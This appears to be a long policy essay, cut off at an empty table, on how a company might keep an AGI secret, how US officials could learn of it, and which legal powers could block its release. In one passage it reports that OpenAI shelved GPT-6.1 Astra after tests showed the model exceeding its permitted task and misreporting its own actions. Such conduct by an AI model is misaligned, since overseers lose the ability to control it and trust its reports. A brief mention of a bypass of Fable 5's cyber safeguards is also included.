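In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a company would probably keep its AGI secret for months unless companies or governments commit to openness. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few research teams would know what the system can do. The leaders would fear a public backlash, faster racing by competitors, and a government order to stop. Kokotajlo thinks this secrecy would be dangerous. He allows one exception to this prediction, in which a company can train AGI only by letting it learn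 from millions of customers.

Kokotajlo also expects the company to tell the White House, because a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to defend it than to shut it down if an employee later exposed it. If so, the government's leaders would learn of AGI long before any public release, and a company probably wouldn't release it before the state understood it. Secrecy might not protect the national lead, though. Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese government would find out anyway, just as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress knew little about it.

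### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

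By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an initial update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that about 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were serious. Repairing flaws took much longer than finding them. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked for fewer reports so that they could keep up. Withholding a model for six weeks can give defenders time to find many flaws but not to repair most of them.

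Anthropic said it withheld the model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the danger credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The restriction also cost Anthropic less than selling to no one would have, because partners would pay $125 per million output tokens, about four times the price of GPT-5.5, once their free credits, worth up to $100 million, ran out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June. By October, vetted security professionals could apply for a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

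Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and it had been discussing the model with US officials. It cited the model's abilities as a reason to keep that lead, but didn't say it was withholding the model to protect the lead. The restriction may still have helped the United States, since the launch partners were mostly American.

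### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its permitted task and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

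The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Commercial interests also made the decision easier. Customers who delegate work to a model want to know what it has done, so these faults made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. In one test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards had done so 48 percent of the time. Releasing a successor that behaved worse would have embarrassed the company.

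OpenAI also had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and the day after the news of the shelving, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the shelving, it launched a better Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they held back for safety reasons, and neither cited the need to protect a national lead. They would have had no safety reason to delay a model that obeyed its users and had effective safeguards, however useful it was to a rival state. The two cases therefore suggest that companies will sometimes delay a profitable model, but not that they would do so to protect a national lead.

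GPT-6.2 Astra is also evidence against the hidden frontier argument. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If companies withheld models as soon as they became useful for research, OpenAI would have withheld this one. Instead, it released the model with tighter monitoring and filters, at $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI might still withhold a system that could do the research without human help.

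Kokotajlo's expectation is harder to test. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra openly, with talk of an AGI era, but Astra doesn't meet his strict definition of AGI. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, so companies can keep a strong model quiet for a while even when dozens of organisations have access. If a company had kept a model secret for longer, outsiders would have no record of it to compare with these launches.

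## How could a government learn of such a system before its release?

No federal law requires an American company to tell the government that it has built AGI, so officials depend mainly on what companies choose to tell them. The most important channel is a voluntary scheme that President Trump created on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Officials could also get some warning through outside testers, state laws and the companies' own staff.

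### Executive Order 14409

Trump set up the scheme in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cyber defence) 60 days to design it with other departments. The scheme has four steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, and so in effect decides which models the scheme covers.
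2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

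A developer can decline all of this. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto over a launch and that developers kept control of the timing.

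The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so officials also have however long that restricted release lasts before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company could offer only a week. The order specifies no period for a company that releases a system to the public straight from internal use. Under an earlier draft, companies would have been asked to give access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cites.

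Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on the government's use of AI. It directs national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This access could be as useful as the formal tests, because an analyst who uses frontier models every day is more likely to notice that a new one is far better than the last, and to see why that matters.

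### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026, but the administration declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the agencies widened the definition of a covered model beyond cyber skill, the scheme would give better warning of AGI than the order's text suggests.

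Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited one of its own launches at the government's request. Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. He argues that a scheme is voluntary "in name only" if companies expect punishment for refusing.

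Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to secret rules that one person controls. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. A commentator at another think tank made a similar charge in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The commentator had argued when Trump signed the order that it really established an involuntary preapproval system, and by 26 June he thought events had proved him right.

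The pressure that Conner objects to may well make the scheme a better source of warning. Suppose that telling officials about a model delays its launch, which costs the company *D*. Keeping quiet carries a chance *q* that the government later forces the company to withdraw the model, which costs *L*. Telling officials is then the cheaper choice when:

*D* < *qL*

A month's delay from telling officials before a release might cost Anthropic about $770 million. If a forced withdrawal cost a month's revenue, about $3.85 billion, telling officials would be cheaper whenever the chance of withdrawal was above 20 percent. Few executives would have put the chance that high before June 2026, but some might now.

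Fear can also discourage early disclosure. A company that expects officials to delay its model's release for months has a reason to tell them about it as late as possible, or to understate its capabilities when it does.

### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but that day it gave the models only to a small group of partners, whose details it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that the officials had asked it to start with a limited release.

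Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said this level of government access should not become permanent. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI opened the models to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

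The GPT-5.6 case is the best evidence so far that the American government can learn of a frontier model and act before the public gets it. Officials heard about the model, decided that it mattered and obtained a delay, all before the framework existed. But they heard about it from OpenAI, and the delay lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI hasn't said how long before the launch officials first saw what the models could do. Altman's wording suggests that they asked for the delay late in the planning.

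The government's part in choosing customers then seems to have grown. In mid-July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that the two companies now needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. If the sources are right, this goes further than the joint choice in the order. It also gives companies less reason to report a strong model, because they may lose their say over who buys it first.

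### What a cyber test could miss

The agencies' classified tests measure skill at attacking and defending computers rather than general ability. A true AGI would probably still reach any threshold set at or below the level of skilled hackers, because it would match them too. However, the tests could miss a system that was excellent at research and engineering but poor at hacking, which a company could build by, for example, leaving security material out of its training data.

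A bigger problem is that officials might misinterpret a high score. Claude Mythos Preview and a true AGI might both count as covered frontier models, and the government might then treat both as hacking tools. It would sensibly ask banks and power companies to repair their software, but might not consider what the system could do for a rival's economy or weapons research. In the terms of Wasil and colleagues, the government would have succeeded at detection but failed at escalation.

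The Congressional Research Service identifies three other possible gaps in the scheme: major developers might not take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and the review might be too short. Better staff alone would struggle to make up for a short review, because even a model's own developer can take a long time to find out what it can do. OpenAI did not report the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score until July, after the launch, so an official who had tested the model for 30 days without them would have seen the lower score.

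The tests are also rather weak. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that existing frameworks for evaluating security skills "are not fantastic". He thinks Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs, but that Anthropic exaggerated its lead. Officials therefore can't rely on the developer's description to make up for poor tests. Stamos was talking about publicly known frameworks, and the NSA's classified tests may be better.

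### A timeline from training to launch

Suppose a company finishes training an AGI on day 0 and releases it to the public on day 180, the middle of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. Trusted partners get the model 13 days before the public, as with GPT-5.6, and the government has access for its full 30 days before the partners do. Officials would then first learn of the system when they receive access on day 137, 43 days before the public release.

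| What the company does | When officials first know | Time left before the public launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reports large training runs to the government | Before day 0 | More than 180 days |
| Admits outside evaluators who may talk to officials | About day 0 | About 180 days |
| Offers only the 30 days of access | Day 137 | 43 days |
| Tells no officials but releases to partners first | Day 167 | 13 days |
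| Tells no officials and launches to everyone at once | Day 180 | None |

If a company asked during development whether its model was covered, officials would have at least as much time before release as they would with evaluators inside the company. The order lets companies ask this early, but each company decides when to ask.

The United States once had the rule in the top row. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A report of a training run gives the government early notice but little detail, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do while it is still being trained.

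With the 30-day access alone, the company would use its AGI internally for 137 days, about three-quarters of the six-month period, before officials saw it. That delay is serious for anyone worried about loss of control, but it matters less for a premature public release, because officials can prepare from the day they learn of the system until the day the public gets it. If the company kept the model for a year instead of six months, officials would still have 43 days.

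If testing takes the whole 30 days, 13 days remain for officials to convince their superiors and act. Judging by 2026, that is enough time for some responses and far too little for others. The government obtained a limited launch of GPT-5.6 without a finished procedure. An executive order came 56 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the framework took about two more months to finish. Working out how the armed forces and the economy should use AGI would take longer still. Officials who learned of AGI on day 137 would therefore probably spend the time trying to postpone the launch rather than preparing for it. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have given them about twice as long.

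### Testing agreements and evaluators inside companies

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of NIST, its standards institute. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements do not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish test results. Google, Microsoft and several others agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

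CAISI may be better placed than the NSA to recognise AGI, because it tests more than cyber skill, as it did with GLM-5.2. But a company could wait until shortly before launch to hand over a model, which would leave CAISI with the same shortage of time.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see a model much earlier. In an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". He also proposed that companies assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and suggested that they might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such a wait would also give officials two or three months before the company used the new model to build a stronger one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic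 says it already does many of the things in the outline.

A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to it within 72 hours. The dangers that would justify blocking a model under the bill are biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the reporting duty covers the same dangers, an evaluator would not have to report a safe, obedient AGI that was about to go on sale. A small change to the text could add a duty to report a sudden jump in general ability, though somebody would have to define what counts as one.

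*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes national rules that would place a dedicated team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company builds them. The precedents are the examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. Health, defence and intelligence agencies would join NIST and the national laboratories in setting hazard levels for AI within six months, much as the government already sets safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

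Federal examiners would give the government the earliest and most direct knowledge of an unreleased AGI. The proposed hazard levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the examiners would also need instructions to look for strategic value. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A rival that broke into those systems might learn of an AGI as soon as the government did.

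### State laws and company staff

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required the largest developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. More usefully for early warning, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office could therefore learn of a dangerous unreleased model before the federal government does.

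The California law covers disasters such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so a company could comply fully without mentioning that its new model can do an engineer's work. A summary sent to a state office also might not reach the National Security Council quickly. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill, which borrows language from California, would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would help the federal government only if its own reporting channel were at least as good as the state channels it replaced.

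A government may learn of such a system soonest from employees. A researcher who watches a model take over her own job will know that something has changed well before an auditor does. But she may have signed a confidentiality agreement, own a lot of company stock, and not know which official to tell. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House's Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That makes him an obvious person for a worried company or employee to call, and he also sees what spies report about rival programmes.

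### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

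CNA reports that officials and companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance.

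None of these milestones includes telling the government what an unreleased model can do. The auditors will be looking for models that misbehave, so an AGI that behaved well could pass every check before its release. The accord may still help indirectly. Officials could ask for an auditor's notes, and companies could mention upcoming models at their regular meetings with the task force.

Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that "as the models are getting more powerful, it’s harder to conduct oversight of them." If she is right, audits will be least informative for the most powerful models, including any AGI a company is preparing to release.

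### What Congress might require

Many people who study these channels think voluntary disclosure has already failed. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal use and release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, also wants the government to see more of what companies do with models internally and to have its means of response ready before the next major incident.

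In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to make companies disclose any work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and submit that work to audits, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

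Trahan's change may be the most useful of these proposals for this concern. An AI system that can do most of the work of AI research is close to AGI by almost any definition, and this kind of system would also widen a lead fastest. Companies would have to report how they use their models, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a test to reveal what the models can do. A company could argue about what "little human involvement" means, but it would struggle to hide from auditors that it had stopped assigning people to the work.

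These are still proposals. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto a bill, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

Even if officials learn of an AGI in time, they have to decide whether to believe it. Predd and colleagues at RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times to see how people would handle this. Participants first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI, and that the company wants direct government support. They must recommend a course of action to the president.

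Participants had to judge technical claims in both halves of the scenario, China's timetable and the American company's announcement. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage, which suggests they didn't think it could do so yet. How much time participants thought they had depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who saw it as a decisive advantage recommended aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Others, more worried about safety, were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

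In the scenario, the company approaches the government voluntarily and has a reason to exaggerate because it wants help. A company about to release AGI prematurely might say nothing, or might sincerely believe that its system was just another product. The organisers also gave participants the news, so the exercise did not test whether officials would have found out themselves. The findings come from discussions, which did not measure how often people judged correctly.

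Better tests would have settled only part of the participants' disagreement. Once a test has shown that a model writes software as well as a skilled engineer, officials still have to judge whether that gives the country a lasting advantage, which also depends on adoption, chips and the pace of AI research. They could study those factors before any company has AGI, which would leave them much less to work out in the last 43 days.

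## Which legal powers could stop or limit a release?

Congress has never passed a law designed to stop the release of an AI model. When the US government forced two frontier models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which normally govern what companies send abroad. The models were back on the market within three weeks, and no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

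Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a more capable companion model, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign staff in its own American offices. Some legal summaries confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

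A law-firm briefing on Mondaq reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) published a log of a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program received its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and its first error message at 9:59. If the deadline was 90 minutes, at least one customer still had access about three hours after it passed.

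On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day, but in July Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American institutions.

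The government and Anthropic gave very different reasons for the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the failure gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the whole affair took about 24 hours from when Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

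Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. It said the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find. The US government had also helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Outsiders can't tell who was right because neither side has published enough of the evidence.

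A third possible explanation, closer to the worry about a national lead, is that the government took a model off the market partly to stop a rival from copying it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

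Other evidence suggests the June order had a different motive. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the armed forces used its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Restricting only Anthropic's model does little to protect the lead if a rival can sign up for an equally capable American one.

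Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion did on 23 June. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion, which makes software for trial lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July because the government had withdrawn the order. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

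### Is answering a question an export?

Under the 2018 Act, Commerce decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It normally does this through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, and nobody outside the company has to know. Commerce had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the Anthropic order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

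The letter to Anthropic was based on a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about such users. But it finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person, whatever their country.

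The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A Chinese engineer who opens the weights at an American laboratory has probably received an export. It is much less clear that a customer has, because the customer only receives answers to questions and doesn't see the weights or the code.

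Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Between 2009 and 2014 the department also issued three opinions, still on its website, which companies take to mean that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The vote suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

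The government's best reply is probably that if a rival can train its own model on enough answers, a process called distillation, then selling those answers gradually passes on some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is good but imperfect, since distilling an AGI might be far easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code.

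Commerce could also try to control a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to make a controlled missile part might need a licence of its own. According to Just Security, the debate about weights has largely obscured the question of controlling outputs. This legal theory would suit a narrow ban on certain answers, enforced with filters. Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign use only if the filters didn't work, and it and Anthropic disagreed about whether they did. A narrow ban would leave a rival free to use an AGI for ordinary commercial work, which rarely produces anything on the control list.

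Even on the government's reading, export law restricts only foreigners' access. A company that could verify citizenship could therefore still sell AGI to every American after receiving an export order. The order against Anthropic cut off all customers only because the company had no way to verify citizenship. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With a working check, American customers would keep access under a future order, but so would anyone who could borrow an American's account.

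A ban on foreign nationals could also lock some of a laboratory's own staff out of its models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban locks out most of those laboratories' engineers. This conclusion is overstated, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't cover. Still, Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could exclude some of the people needed to repair the fault that worried the government.

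### Why published weights escape export control

Export rules don't apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Books in public libraries and files on open websites qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible argument that the exclusion covered its models because they were so widely available. The argument seems weak for a hosted model like Fable 5, because the public could use it but never had a copy to share. It is much stronger for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and share.

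The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it wrote the first export rule for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted any model whose weights were already public. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than a published model. One company could therefore have freed many of its competitors' models from control by publishing a model trained with more computing than theirs.

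The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No published export rule now lists model weights as such, so Commerce would have to write a new rule or send another letter to restrict them.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because the developer loses control of the weights once they are published. The most obvious time to act is while the weights are still private, when the Commerce Department could send the company a letter requiring a licence to post them. The company might respond that posting the weights publishes them, which takes them outside the rules at the moment of export. Courts haven't settled whether that argument would work for model weights.

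Commerce could also change the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. Some of these files remain under control even after someone posts them on the internet. A similar exception for the weights of certain models would let the government punish an American company for publishing them, but it would do little about copies already abroad.

Export controls on chips could also limit who can run a downloaded AGI. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. Because the licence covers shipping the chips, which is plainly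 an export, the Commerce Department doesn't have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export too.

The limit is 12 million units of what the regulations call total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the earlier illustrative rate of 32 chips and 50 tasks per copy, those chips could run 23 copies and about 1,150 tasks, which could be enough for a serious hacking campaign. The rule also does nothing about chips already in China or chips that Chinese companies make.

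### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide power over foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury enforces most sanctions under this law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Act therefore seems to suit hosted AI better than export law does. For example, the Treasury could forbid dealings with named Chinese laboratories without cutting off Canadian programmers.

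However, Congress has barred the president from using the Act to control "informational materials", such as books, films and news. When President Trump used the Act against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020, two federal judges cited this exemption in blocking his restrictions. Legion's lawyers argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too, but the case ended before a judge ruled on that argument.

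The Treasury has traditionally applied the exemption to works that already exist, not to works made to order for a foreign customer. On that view, weights already posted online would have a better claim to the exemption than answers a model has not yet generated. The government could reply that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, since people run them instead of reading them. Harvard Law Review concludes that emergency powers would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export law. Those powers would provide a stronger basis if officials used them only against particular buyers.

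### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry supply the armed forces. The president can order a company to fill defence contracts before other orders, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when he required companies to report large training runs. The act's main powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

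A president could use the priority power to make a company serve the government first. If officials ordered enough work from a new AGI, the company might have few chips left for other customers, which would make the public launch slow or small. But the company could still sell any remaining capacity. It could also publish the weights, since other people would then supply the chips to run the model.

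The allocation power goes further, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, to keep masks and surgical gloves from leaving the country. The Act lets the government control the general civilian market in this way only if the president finds that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might meet that test. A model probably would not, because anyone with the file can copy it almost for free. The Act is therefore much better suited to giving the government early access to an AGI than to preventing others from getting it.

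### Patent secrecy and nuclear secrets

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it in a patent would harm national security. Orders last a year but are renewable, and several thousand are in force. In 1978 the government placed one on a cipher designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. It withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested.

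A patent secrecy order could stop a company from publishing the method behind an AGI, but only if the company had applied for a patent. A laboratory that keeps its methods as trade secrets files no application for the patent office to restrict. An order also might not prevent the company from selling access to the model, since customers don't see how it works.

Officials can't simply classify a private company's model. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which might include a model built under a defence contract but not an ordinary commercial one.

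Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule would probably cover a workable bomb design produced by an AGI, but nobody has decided whether it would also cover the weights of a model capable of producing one.

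Congress could pass a law like this making AGI born secret. It would have to define what is secret much more broadly than it did for nuclear weapons, because the methods that produce an AGI may be similar to those that produce a translation program or a search engine. A researcher could break such a law without knowing that her result was important.

The table compares the powers against three kinds of release, assuming that officials act before the launch.

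| Power | Public hosted access | Publishing the weights | Publishing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
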